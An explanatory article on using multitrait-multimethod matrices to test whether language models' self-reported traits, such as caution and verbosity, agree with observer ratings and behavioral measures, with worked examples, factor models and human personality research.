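# Do Language Models' Self-Reported Traits Match What Observers and Behavior Show? The Multitrait-Multimethod Evidence

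## What a multitrait-multimethod matrix shows

A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of the correlations that result when researchers measure several traits, each by several methods. The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed it in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* as a check on tests of personality and ability. They explained how to build the table and which patterns in it count as evidence that a test measures the intended trait. Researchers have recently applied the matrix to large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models will fill in a personality questionnaire on request and give much the same answers each time. The matrix is a way to find out whether those answers have anything to do with how a model behaves.

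Caution, for example, can be measured in three ways. A model can fill in a questionnaire with statements such as "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable", where stronger agreement indicates more caution. People who have not seen the questionnaire answers can read the model's replies to ordinary users and rate how guarded the replies seem. A script can count the refusal phrases in the same replies. If caution is a real property of models and all three methods capture it, models that score high on one should also score high on the other two.

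Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, made a similar comparison of self-reports, human ratings and counts of refusal phrases, and the three measures of guardedness disagreed. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model in the pool, while human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above the average. The refusal count could not resolve this disagreement. Models with more refusal phrases got lower guardedness ratings from humans (a correlation of −.42), and Contreras set the count aside as invalid. Llama 4 Maverick's self-description may be wrong, the raters may have reacted to tone, or "guardedness" may combine habits that do not go together in models. Scores on this one trait cannot show which explanation is right.

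### Traits, methods and scores

A trait is a tendency that varies between respondents and should appear across occasions and methods. The most widely used set of traits for people is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers who study language models also define their own traits, such as verbosity or deference to the user. A method is a way of obtaining a trait score, and the methods in this field are self-report, observer rating and behavioral measurement.

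Self-report usually means a questionnaire on which the respondent rates each statement, for example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the trait score is the average rating. On a forward-keyed item, such as Contreras's verbosity item "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", agreement counts toward the trait. On a reverse-keyed item, such as "I match the length of my response to the complexity of the question", agreement counts against it, so the scorer subtracts the answer from 6 before averaging. Using both kinds of item guards against response bias, here the habit of answering toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. A model that answers 4 to both items gets a 4 and a 2, which average to a neutral 3, whereas with only forward-keyed items it would have been scored as verbose.

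In an observer rating, someone other than the respondent scores what the respondent wrote. The observer can be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's outputs. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) give their judge a written scale for each question. On an assertiveness question, a 1 means the writer almost never states a view, and a 5 means the writer pushes others toward a preferred direction and holds out when they disagree. In the prompt, they also tell the judge to ignore length and vivid wording.

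For a behavioral measure, researchers record what the model does and use a fixed rule, rather than anyone's impressions, to turn the record into a number, such as words per answer, the share of requests refused, or the option picked in a described situation. Studies differ, though, on what counts as behavior. Zhang and colleagues count choices between actions in an imagined situation as behavior, whereas Contreras classifies quite similar items, which ask a model which response it would be most likely to give, as self-report.

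Some studies add a persona prompt, which tells a model to answer or act as a described character. Researchers can use these prompts to make a hundred respondents out of one model. A between-model correlation is calculated across different models, while a within-model correlation is calculated across different personas, prompts or settings of a single model. A high within-model correlation does not imply a high between-model correlation.

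The correlation itself is a number from −1 to 1. For scores x and y from the same respondents, with bars for the averages, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

An ordinary correlation is positive when respondents who are above average on one measure also tend to be above average on the other. It ignores differences in overall level, so if every model overstated its caution by one scale point, the correlation with the observers' ratings would not change. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a concordance coefficient, which such shifts do lower. For personas of well-known characters and public figures, the agreement between self-report and judged answers is .71 by the ordinary correlation and .59 by concordance. A multitrait-multimethod matrix normally contains ordinary correlations, so it shows whether methods rank respondents similarly but not whether they give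 them the same scores.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error. Researchers estimate it by repeating a measurement or by comparing scores from two halves of the items. Contreras gave every model each item 30 times, and the trait scores from the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or higher with those from the last 15.

### Why one method cannot validate itself

A figure like .965 shows that the same procedure gives the same result twice, which does not prove that the questionnaire works. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one continuum. They define reliability as the agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as the agreement when the methods are as different as possible.

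*Open Communication about the invalidity of the race IAT*, which reprints Schimmack's 2010 article on construct validity, describes a study in which 11,284 people reported their weight and then stepped on a scale several weeks later. The two figures correlated at .98. This is strong evidence for the self-reports because what people say about their weight doesn't affect the scale's reading. If the researchers had asked for people's weight twice instead, they might have found a similar correlation, but it wouldn't have shown whether people answered honestly.

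Every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske call each test a "trait-method unit", meaning that it combines the content of a trait with a procedure that could also measure other traits. Respondents differ in how they react to both the content and the procedure. Suppose self-reported caution and self-reported verbosity correlate at .60 across a set of models. Cautious models may really write longer answers because they add caveats, or some models may simply agree with most statements put to them. More questionnaires of the same kind can't separate these explanations, because the tendency to agree would affect those too. A second method that isn't affected by this tendency might separate them.

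Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. It does not by itself show that the methods measure that trait. If self-reported caution correlates at .50 with a judge's ratings of caution, and also at .50 with the judge's ratings of verbosity and of humor, the two methods agree on something, perhaps general polish, but there is no reason to call it caution. Researchers also need discriminant validity, which means that measures meant for different traits can be told apart. Campbell and Fiske argue that any new trait name brings this requirement with it, because whoever proposes the name means to distinguish the trait from those already in use.

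Their classic case of failure is "social intelligence". In data that R. L. Thorndike published in 1936, three subtests of social intelligence correlated at .23 to .31 with one another, but at .29 to .48 with subtests of mental alertness. The social intelligence subtests converged a little, but the correlations gave no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Campbell and Fiske accept convergence between two clearly distinct methods as a satisfactory minimum, but a study can never fully establish discrimination because it can't include every rival trait. For example, a study that separates caution from verbosity may not have separated caution from politeness.

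### The entries and the criteria

The matrix has one row and one column for every trait-method unit. Each number in it belongs to one of four kinds.

| Entry | Campbell and Fiske's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | monotrait-monomethod | the caution questionnaire with itself, on repetition |
| Same trait, different methods | monotrait-heteromethod | self-reported caution with observers' ratings of caution |
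| Different traits, same method | heterotrait-monomethod | self-reported caution with self-reported verbosity |
| Different traits, different methods | heterotrait-heteromethod | self-reported caution with observers' ratings of verbosity |

Campbell and Fiske then set four criteria:

1. Same-trait, different-method correlations should differ from zero and be large enough to make further work worthwhile.
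2. Each of them should be higher than the correlations, in its own row and column, between different traits measured by those same two methods.
3. Each should also be higher than the correlations between its trait and other traits measured by the same method.
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods supply the scores.

The first criterion tests convergent validity, and the others concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske remark that published tests frequently fail the second, even though it seems obvious, and they expected most tests to fail the third. For the fourth, Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe a simple index, which is computed by listing the correlations among the traits within each of two methods and then correlating the two lists. They add, as a corollary, that the average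 size of those correlations should be similar across methods.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Sixty language models have scores on two traits, caution and verbosity. The self-report scores come from a questionnaire, and the observer scores come from human raters who read a sample of each model's answers. For behavior, caution is the share of harmless but borderline requests that the model refuses, and verbosity is its average number of words per answer. Reliabilities are in parentheses, and the same-trait, different-method correlations are in bold.

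| | Caution, self-report | Verbosity, self-report | Caution, observers | Verbosity, observers | Caution, behavior | Verbosity, behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, self-report | (.90) | | | | | |
| Verbosity, self-report | .30 | (.88) | | | | |
| Caution, observers | **.45** | .12 | (.80) | | | |
| Verbosity, observers | .15 | **.48** | .25 | (.82) | | |
| Caution, behavior | **.40** | .14 | **.50** | .13 | (.85) | |
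| Verbosity, behavior | .10 | **.42** | .16 | **.55** | .20 | (.95) |

Convergence first. The six bold values run from .40 to .55. With 60 models a correlation has to reach about .25 to differ from zero at the usual 5 percent level, so all six pass. (With 25 models the bar would be about .40, and the lowest values would be marginal.)

The next check compares correlations across methods. Self-reported caution correlates at .45 with observed caution, which is higher than the correlation between self-reported caution and observed verbosity (.15) or between self-reported verbosity and observed caution (.12). The other five bold values also pass this check. The narrowest margin is in the block that joins self-report and behavior, where the correlation for caution is .40 and the comparison values are .14 and .10.

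The margins are smaller in the comparison within methods. Caution and verbosity correlate at .30 in the questionnaires, .25 in the observers' ratings and .20 in behavior. Every bold value exceeds these, but the .40 exceeds the questionnaires' .30 by only .10. With 60 models, a 95 percent confidence interval around .40 runs from about .16 to .59, so a reader who checks this criterion by eye is relying on a difference that could easily be due to chance. Marsh and colleagues criticize the original procedure for lacking significance tests and for using observed correlations, which random error distorts. They propose estimating the correlations from a statistical model with several indicators for each score, then testing the differences formally.

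A real test of the pattern criterion takes at least three traits. With only two, as here, we can check only whether their correlations have the same sign and roughly the same size. The nine caution-verbosity correlations do, as all are positive and between .10 and .30.

Caution and verbosity correlate at .20 to .30 when the same method measures both, and at .10 to .16 when different methods do. Campbell and Fiske interpret such a gap as a sign of method variance, the part of the differences in scores that comes from how the traits are measured. In their own invented matrix, the corresponding values are .51 and .22.

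Now change four entries and leave the rest, including the reliabilities, alone.

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Caution: self-report with observers | .45 | .08 |
| Caution: self-report with behavior | .40 | .05 |
| Self-report: caution with verbosity | .30 | .65 |
| Observers: caution with verbosity | .25 | .60 |

The values of .08 and .05 fail the convergence criterion. They are also lower than the different-trait values beside them, so self-reported caution now correlates slightly more with observed verbosity (.15) than with observed caution. The .65 suggests that the differences in self-reported caution come from something that affects both questionnaires, such as a habit of agreeing. A reliability of .90 does not reveal these problems.

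The observers' ratings fail in a less visible way. Their caution scores correlate at .50 with actual refusals and their verbosity scores at .55 with actual word counts, which alone would suggest good convergent validity. But the two sets of scores correlate even more strongly with each other, at .60, a problem that a study of only one trait could not have detected. Perhaps the raters take long answers full of caveats as a sign of caution, or let one overall impression color both ratings, which psychologists call a halo effect. The ratings still contain usable information about each trait, since .50 and .55 are far above the correlations between ratings of one trait and behavior on the other, which are .16 and .13.

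Real matrices can look worse, as in the 1934 data that Campbell and Fiske reprint on schoolchildren's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. One method was ratings by fellow pupils and the other was a word-association test. The pupils' ratings of the four traits correlated at .63 to .78 with one another, not far below their reliabilities of .74 to .89. Pupils who rated a classmate as honest tended to rate that classmate as courteous and poised too. The ratings correlated with the test at only .10 to .16 for the same trait. The test was unreliable (.28 to .42), which must explain part of the low agreement. Campbell and Fiske warn against ever judging these correlations without the reliabilities of both measures, but they still describe the picture as "almost total invalidity".

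### Full and partial matrices

A full matrix measures at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and shows the correlations between all the scores. Among language-model studies, Zhang and colleagues' comes closest to the classical design. They give models persona prompts and measure six personality traits by questionnaire, scenario choices and judged free-text answers. This produces 18 scores and 153 correlations, 18 of which are between scores for the same trait from different methods. They report that measurements of the same trait by different methods agreed more than measurements of different traits in 68 percent of tests on personas of well-known characters and public figures. The figures were 75 and 63 percent for personas drawn from two collections of chat logs.

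Those rates rule out a response style that raises or lowers all six traits together, but the three methods could still share other influences because the same model produced the self-reports, the choices and the free-text answers. Campbell and Fiske wanted methods with no prior reason to share variance. Where that was impossible, they asked researchers to vary the data sources, observer roles and scoring as much as they could. Here the format and scoring vary somewhat, but all three outputs come from one model under one persona prompt.

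More often, language-model studies fill in only part of the table, commonly by comparing two questionnaires. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) cites the multitrait-multimethod matrix and correlates two Big Five inventories, the IPIP-NEO and the BFI. It treats a trait's discriminant validity as established when the correlation between the two inventories exceeds the comparison correlations by more than .40 on average. This is a sensible check on whether the scales distinguish the five traits. But both inventories are self-report, so the same response bias can affect both, and agreement between them lies near the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum. A model could pass the check with near-perfect values and still behave in ways unrelated to either profile.

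Contreras also calls a table a multitrait-multimethod matrix, but it departs further from the original design. It correlates five traits written for language models with the Big Five, again measuring both sets by questionnaire. Because the two sets contain different traits, the table has no true same-trait correlations, and its largest correlation is .53. Contreras reads it as a rough map of where the two sets overlap. The study's evidence on self-report and behavior comes from a separate comparison, in which human raters and LLM judges score the same five traits as the questionnaire.

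The other common fragment is a comparison of one questionnaire with one task. Contreras recounts a 2024 result by Li and colleagues in which the model Mixtral-8×7B scored 2 out of 5 on extraversion in the BFI and 5 out of 5 in a short scenario designed to bring out extraverted behavior. The gap is large, but a single model yields no correlation, and a single trait gives no comparison values. The scenario might measure helpfulness, which most assistants would show, or the questionnaire might be at fault. In 1959 Campbell and Fiske wrote that the two fragments they met most often in the literature were two methods applied to one trait and several traits measured by one method. They thought either was apt to hide how much of a score came from the method.

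## How trait variance and method variance are separated

A researcher who applies Campbell and Fiske's criteria to a matrix can tell that the method matters, but not how much of each score it accounts for. Kenny (2012) lists this among the limits of judging the correlations by eye in *Multitrait Multimethod Matrix*. To estimate the trait and method parts, psychologists write each score as a sum that includes both and work out which correlations that sum implies.

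### A score as a sum

Take a score x, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1:

x = λT + μM + e

T is the respondent's standing on the trait. M is the respondent's reaction to the method, such as a habit of agreeing with statements, and e is random error. The loadings λ and μ are the weights of the trait and the method. T and M also have mean 0 and variance 1, and the usual assumption is that T, M and e do not correlate with one another. The variance of the score then splits into three shares:

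1 = λ² + μ² + variance of e

The first share is trait variance and the second is method variance. The loading λ is also the correlation between the score and the trait. Schimmack calls this correlation the construct validity coefficient and squares it to get the share of valid variance. Self-reported weight correlates .98 with weight measured on a scale, so if the scale is accurate, 96 percent of the variance in self-reported weight is valid.

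The correlation between two such scores is the average of their product. When we multiply the two sums, every term that pairs a trait with a method, or an error with anything else, averages to zero. This leaves

r = λ₁λ₂φ + μ₁μ₂ψ

where φ is the correlation between the two traits and ψ the correlation between the two methods. If both scores measure the same trait, φ is 1, and if they share a method, ψ is 1. The table gives the results when all scores have the same loadings. The last column uses a trait loading of .4 and a method loading of .8, with uncorrelated traits and uncorrelated methods.

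| Entry | Expected value | λ = .4, μ = .8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | λ² + μ² | .80 |
| Same trait, different methods | λ² + μ²ψ | .16 |
| Different traits, same method | λ²φ + μ² | .64 |
| Different traits, different methods | λ²φ + μ²ψ | 0 |

These scores have a reliability of .80, which many researchers would accept, but only 16 percent of their variance comes from the trait. Another 64 percent comes from the method, M, and would also appear in a questionnaire on any other trait in the same format. Repeating the questionnaire cannot reveal this, because M is the same both times. A questionnaire with a trait loading of .7 and a method loading of .3 would have a reliability of only .58, but 49 percent of its variance would come from the trait. Choosing between the two by reliability would therefore favor the worse measure of the trait.

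The same-trait correlation is .16 only if the methods are uncorrelated. If the methods correlate at .5, it rises to .48, which looks like decent convergence although two thirds of it comes from the methods. The different-trait correlation across methods also rises, from 0 to .32, so the gap between the two is still .16. Campbell and Fiske called this gap relative validity and thought it may be all that researchers can hope to establish in practice. The gap equals λ²(1 − φ). Shared method variance cancels out, but the gap understates the trait variance when the traits correlate positively.

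What counts as M depends partly on what the researcher wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske point out that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another is studying. For example, a tendency to agree with any statement is method variance in a questionnaire on caution, but a researcher who studies sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might want to measure it.

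### Working backward from the correlations

Nobody observes T or M, so the loadings have to come from the correlations. For a single trait, three uncorrelated methods are enough. Each same-trait correlation is then a product of two trait loadings, and a little algebra gives

λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

In the invented matrix of 60 models, self-reported caution correlated at .45 with observers' ratings and at .40 with refusals, and the ratings correlated at .50 with refusals. The trait therefore accounts for .45 × .40 / .50, or 36 percent, of the variance in self-reports. The reliability of the self-reports was .90, so another 54 percent of their variance is systematic but unrelated to the caution that the other methods measure.

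In the altered matrix, where the self-report correlations fell to .08 and .05, the trait share of the self-reports is below 1 percent, which seems right. But the same formula gives the observers' ratings a trait share of 80 percent, which is all of their reliable variance, even though the observers' ratings of caution and verbosity correlated at .60. The 80 percent figure depends on the ratio of .08 to .05. Swapping the two values, a change well within chance, lowers it to 31 percent.

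Three loadings on one factor usually have a unique solution, but if one of them is zero, the data no longer determine the other two. Brannick and Spector (1990) call this empirical underidentification in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. With language models, the self-report loading could plausibly be close to zero. A design with self-report, one kind of observer and one behavioral measure could then show that the self-reports are uninformative, but not how good the other two measures are.

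Three correlations are also too few to test the assumption that the methods are independent. Schimmack demonstrates this with a study of people's emotions that used retrospective self-ratings, daily self-ratings and ratings by acquaintances. The self-ratings appeared much more valid than the acquaintances' ratings. This may be because people know their own feelings better than others do, or because the two kinds of self-rating share a bias. The three correlations fit both explanations perfectly. A study of language models that used two questionnaires and one behavioral task would have the same problem. The questionnaires would agree with each other and the task would appear less valid, whether or not the questionnaires shared a bias.

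### Factor models of the whole matrix

When a study measures several traits, researchers can estimate all the loadings together using confirmatory factor analysis. They specify which factors each score depends on, and a program searches for the loadings and factor correlations that best reproduce the observed matrix. Psychologists disagree about how to represent the method.

The correlated-trait, correlated-method model applies the equation above to every score. Each score loads on one trait factor and one method factor. The traits may correlate with one another, and so may the methods. Marsh and colleagues describe the model as the conceptual gold standard because it treats traits and methods alike. *Analysis of Multitrait Multimethod Matrices* notes that it needs at least three traits and three methods. That minimum gives nine scores, with 45 variances and covariances. The model has 33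 unknowns (18 loadings, nine error variances and six factor correlations), so in principle there is more than enough information to estimate them.

In practice, the model often fails to produce usable estimates. When Brannick and Spector fitted it to 18 published matrices, the program failed to converge for 12 of them, and 17 of the 18 solutions contained impossible values such as negative error variances or correlations above 1. Small samples do not seem to be the main reason, because only two of the eight matrices with more than 200 respondents converged, and one of those two solutions also contained impossible values. Marsh and Bailey tried 435 matrices in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* and got usable solutions for 24 percent of those built from real data and 22 percent of those built from simulated data.

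One cause is that quite different parameters can imply the same matrix. Suppose that all scores have the same loadings and that we observe the following correlations:

- .45 for the same trait across methods
- .45 for different traits within a method
- .20 for different traits across methods

The equation has four unknowns here (λ², μ², φ and ψ) and only three values to fix them.

| | Trait share λ² | Trait correlation φ | Method share μ² | Method correlation ψ |
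|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated traits, independent methods | .45 | .44 | .25 | 0 |
| Independent traits, correlated methods | .25 | 0 | .45 | .44 |

Both rows reproduce all three correlations and the same reliability of .70, as do countless mixtures of the two. Even a larger sample would not show whether the trait accounts for 45 percent of the variance or 25 percent. Real loadings are never exactly equal, but Kenny notes that actual data usually come close to this case or to another in which two factors are indistinguishable. The program then searches among many solutions that fit about equally well, some of which contain impossible values.

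A wrong assumption can have the same effect. The correlated-method model assumes that each method has a single dimension of bias. When Marsh and Bailey simulated larger matrices in which each method had two separate biases, the model almost never produced a usable solution. An LLM judge could easily have two biases, for instance if it rated long answers as more careful and friendly answers as more agreeable.

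A model can also fit well and still give implausible estimates. Kenny fits the model to ratings of managers on administration, feedback and consideration by the managers themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates. The model fits well by the usual test, but several trait loadings are weak and one is negative, which would mean that managers with more of the trait get lower scores on one measure of it. He adds that even in solutions that look sound, the method factors tend to include trait variance.

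The correlated-uniqueness model avoids most of these failures by having no method factors. Instead, it lets the parts of the scores that the traits don't explain correlate freely within each method, so a method can have several biases. Two traits are enough if there are three methods. Marsh and Bailey got usable solutions from the model for 99 percent of the real matrices and 96 percent of the simulated ones. But it does not cleanly split the variance into trait, method and error. Kenny uses the average size of the leftover covariances as a rough guide to method variance. In the manager data, this average is .09 for self-ratings and .25 for subordinates' ratings.

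This model also assumes that methods do not correlate with each other. For the ambiguous matrix above, it would always give a trait share of 45 percent, even if the true share were 25 percent. In Marsh and Bailey's simulations the resulting error was small, with trait loadings about .02 too high on average, but their simulated method effects were modest. I expect larger errors when an LLM judge rates language models that resemble it, because a bias common to the judge and the self-reports would count as trait variance.

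Another solution is to drop one method factor. *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* introduced this version to avoid impossible estimates and models with no unique solution. The researcher picks a reference method, and the trait factor is defined as what that method measures reliably. Every other method keeps a factor for the systematic part of its scores that the reference method cannot predict. This suits a study that treats behavior as the standard and wants to know how far self-reports depart from it. But, as Schimmack objects, it assumes that the reference method has no systematic error. A count of refusal phrases, which Contreras had to discard, would have been a poor reference method.

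All these models add method effects to trait effects. Kenny also describes a multiplicative model, in which the correlation between two scores depends on the similarity of the traits times the similarity of the methods. In this model, changing the method weakens correlations and sharing a method does not inflate them, so the high correlations within one questionnaire would be closer to the true values. Kenny concludes that the additive models seem to work better, though few studies have compared them. Marsh and colleagues report that experts do not agree on which factor model to use.

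### Correcting for random error

A simpler adjustment deals with e alone. Random error lowers every correlation, and the correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected r = r_xy / √(r_xx × r_yy)

Here r_xy is the observed correlation, and r_xx and r_yy are the reliabilities of the two measures. In the 1934 data on schoolchildren, pupils' ratings of courtesy correlated at .13 with the word-association test of courtesy. The ratings had a reliability of .82 and the test .28, so the corrected correlation is .13 / √(.82 × .28), or .27. The same calculation gives .22 for honesty, .18 for poise and .28 for school drive. The correction roughly doubles the four correlations, but all of them remain below .30, so the test's unreliability explains only a small part of the low agreement.

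The correction is only as accurate as the reliability estimates it uses. Contreras reports a correlation of .40 between self-reported and human-rated verbosity, which rises to .71 when corrected for the human ratings' reliability of .31. If the true reliability were .60, the corrected correlation would be about .52. At .20 it would be .89, and below .16 it would exceed 1. A reliability estimate from 25 models could easily be off by that much, and Contreras warns that this noise carries over into the corrected values. Reports of such results should therefore give both the uncorrected and corrected correlations.

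Correcting for unreliability also does not remove method variance. Suppose a trait completely determines a behavior. The earlier questionnaire, with a trait loading of .4 and a method loading of .8, correlates with that behavior at .40. Correcting for the questionnaire's reliability of .80 raises this only to .45, whereas dividing by the trait loading gives the true correlation of 1. Schimmack applies the second method to conscientiousness and students' grades, which correlate at .24. If 40 percent of the variance in self-reported conscientiousness is valid, the trait itself correlates with grades at .24 / √.40, or .38. This method requires a trustworthy estimate of the trait loading, which depends on the assumptions used to obtain it.

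### What the correlation is computed over

Every formula so far uses correlations across "respondents". With language models, these correlations can be between models or within a model, and the choice can reverse the result. In this invented example, three models each answer a caution questionnaire and handle borderline requests under three personas. Each cell shows self-reported caution on the 1-to-5 scale, then the share of requests refused.

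| Model | Bold persona | Neutral persona | Careful persona | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0; 33% | 2.5; 42% | 3.0; 45% | 2.5; 40% |
| B | 3.0; 32% | 3.5; 33% | 4.0; 40% | 3.5; 35% |
| C | 4.0; 12% | 4.5; 11% | 5.0; 22% | 4.5; 15% |

Within each model, personas that report more caution mostly refuse more (correlations of .96, .92 and .82). Between models, the correlation of the averages is −.94, with Model C reporting the most caution and refusing least. This could happen if persona prompts change self-description and behavior together, while developers differ in how they train models to describe themselves.

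Choosing the most cautious model requires the between-model correlation, and here the questionnaire scores would lead to the wrong choice. The within-model correlation shows whether a persona prompt changes behavior in the same direction as it changes the questionnaire answers. Pooling all nine rows gives −.62, which is not useful for either purpose. The trait and method loadings can also differ between the two levels.

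### How many models are enough

The sample size for a between-model correlation is the number of models, however many answers each one gives. Contreras collected 258,097 responses but weighted the repeated runs in the factor analysis so that each of the 25 models counted once. Treating 30 runs of 25 models as 750 independent respondents would put a 95 percent interval of about .34 to .46 around a correlation of .40. With 25 models, the interval is about .01 to .69. Both intervals come from Fisher's transformation, which converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the sample size, and converts the limits back.

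| Number of models | 95 percent interval for r = .40 |
|---|---|
| 25 | .01 to .69 |
| 50 | .14 to .61 |
| 100 | .22 to .55 |
| 200 | .28 to .51 |

With 25 models, an observed correlation of .40 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from near zero to strong. Contreras estimates that a study would need about 50 models to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .40.

Even these intervals are too narrow if the models are related. Three sizes of one developer's model may share training data and methods, so they tend to err in the same direction. For example, if 24 models come from eight families of three, and members of a family correlate at .7 on both the questionnaire and the behavioral measure, the sampling variance of a correlation near zero is roughly 1 + 2 × .7 × .7, or nearly two, times what it would be with unrelated models. The 24 models then carry about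 as much information as 12 unrelated ones, for which the interval around .40 would run from about −.23 to .79. Researchers can use standard errors that account for families, or drop one family at a time to see whether the result depends on it, but neither method adds independent cases.

Campbell and Fiske's discriminant criteria require even more models, because they compare correlations with each other. Distinguishing a true correlation of .40 from a true correlation of .10 with 80 percent power would take about 150 models per correlation if the two came from separate samples. The correlations in a matrix come from the same models, which changes the number, but 25 models will rarely be enough.

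Factor models need even more cases, because each loading combines several uncertain correlations. The caution correlations of .45, .40 and .50 gave self-reports a trait share of 36 percent. With only 25 language models, chance could plausibly turn those correlations into .65, .60 and .30, and the formula would then give .65 × .60 / .30, an impossible trait share of 130 percent. A full factor model of three traits and three methods has 33 unknowns, more than the number of language models in such a study.

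Marsh and Bailey cite recommendations of at least 100 cases, and preferably 200, for factor models in which each score depends on one factor. They expect models with both trait and method factors to require more. In their real data, the correlated-method model worked for matrices of seven traits and four methods with 1,556 respondents, but it never worked for small matrices with small samples, although even those samples had at least 125 people. Prompting one language model with different personas can produce that many respondents, but the trait variance is then variance between personas.

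## How far self-reports, observers and behavior agree in people

People's scores on established personality questionnaires agree only moderately with other methods. A friend's ratings typically correlate at .3 to .4 with a person's own, and a laboratory task often correlates at less than .2 with a questionnaire on the same trait. A correlation of .15 between a questionnaire and a task in language models would therefore be similar to what is often found in people, and would not prove that the models describe themselves badly. The human figures are correlations across different people, so the comparable figure for language models is the between-model correlation.

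### Self-reports and observers

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples in which observers rated a total of 44,178 people. The table shows the average correlation between people's self-ratings and a single observer's ratings, before correction for unreliability. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.

| Trait | Relative | Friend | Work colleague | Stranger |
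|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .48 | .40 | .24 | .22 |
| Conscientiousness | .42 | .38 | .18 | .13 |
| Openness | .43 | .37 | .20 | .12 |
| Emotional stability | .43 | .33 | .14 | .08 |
| Agreeableness | .37 | .29 | .23 | .09 |

How close observers are to a person seems to affect their agreement with self-ratings more than how long they have known the person. Spouses' ratings of extraversion correlate at .50 with self-ratings and parents' ratings at .36, although parents have usually known the person longest. Connelly and Ones also describe a study of roommates who had not met before moving in together. After two weeks, the roommates' ratings agreed with self-ratings on most traits about as well as work colleagues' ratings do. After 15 weeks, they agreed about as well as those of friends or relatives.

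A single observer's rating also reflects much of that observer's personal view. Two observers of the same person generally agree at only .30 to .45. When Connelly and Ones correct for this and for the instability of self-ratings, average self-observer agreement rises to between .71 for agreeableness and .82 for conscientiousness. These figures estimate how well self-ratings would match the consensus of an unlimited number of similar observers. When the observers are strangers, the same correction gives only .22 to .43. Adding raters removes individual quirks but can't supply information that none of the raters has.

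Human raters of language models usually read a sample of replies, so they are more like strangers than friends. Strangers who see only a person's text or electronic messages agree with one another at .09 to .23, depending on the trait, while strangers who watch natural behavior agree at .29 to .50. The figures for text come from only three or four samples with about 240 people. They may also underestimate agreement about language models, because text is all of a model's behavior in a chat but only a small part of what a person does.

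Some studies find much higher agreement. In *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, self-reports and informants' reports correlate at .63 to .72 for four of the Big Five traits and at .42 for openness. But the informants' ratings correlate with one another at only .29 to .35. If their errors are independent, one informant's ratings can't correlate with anything at more than about .57, the square root of that agreement. The higher figures therefore probably reflect averages over several informants, a correction for unreliability, or a bias that informants share with the people they rate. The same data also raise a concern about discriminant validity, because people whose informants rated them as more extraverted gave themselves more desirable scores on all of the Big Five.

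The level of agreement between self-reports and observers' ratings does not show which is more accurate when they differ. Vazire (2010) argues in *Who Knows What About a Person?* that the answer depends on the trait's observability and evaluativeness, although people commonly assume that they know themselves best, as Vazire and Mehl document in *Knowing Me, Knowing You*. Observability is how much the trait shows in outward behavior. People should judge themselves more accurately than others do on traits low in observability, such as neuroticism, because they have access to their own worries. Evaluativeness is how strongly people regard one end of the trait as better than the other. Others should be more accurate on highly evaluative traits, such as intelligence, because people have too much at stake to judge themselves fairly.

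This bias can also be unflattering. In the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), Vazire notes that people's motives distort their self-views in many directions. These varied distortions can lower the correlation between self-ratings and observers' ratings, whereas a uniform overestimate would not. WashU's *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010) reports that she tested the model by giving 165 volunteers a series of tasks. She writes for the Association for Psychological Science that self-ratings of intelligence and beauty had almost no relationship to reality, since some people overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves. People close to them often rated them more generously than they rated themselves, but still gave higher ratings to those who were smarter or more beautiful.

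Connelly and Ones instead attribute low agreement on agreeableness, an evaluative trait, to observers differing in whom they find likable, rather than to people hiding their disagreeable side. Relatives' ratings of agreeableness correlate at only .37 with self-ratings, but correcting for unreliability raises this to .91. A low correlation between self-ratings and one observer's ratings could therefore come from biased self-views or from the observer's tastes. Comparing both sets of ratings with behavior might show which, if the measure of behavior is good enough.

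### Questionnaires and laboratory tasks

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) examined such measures in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, using a battery that researchers have since given to language models. In Basel and Berlin, 1,507 adults spent a day completing 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two were questionnaire scores on attitudes such as a liking for thrills. Nine came from behavioral tasks, most of which paid participants according to their choices. In one task, participants pump up a virtual balloon that earns more as it grows but may burst. The other eight measures were reports of actual risky activities, such as smoking, drinking and gambling. The table gives the average correlations, adjusted for age, sex and study center.

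| | Questionnaires | Tasks | Reported activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | .20 | | |
| Tasks | .06 | .08 | |
| Reported activities | .13 | .03 | .18 |

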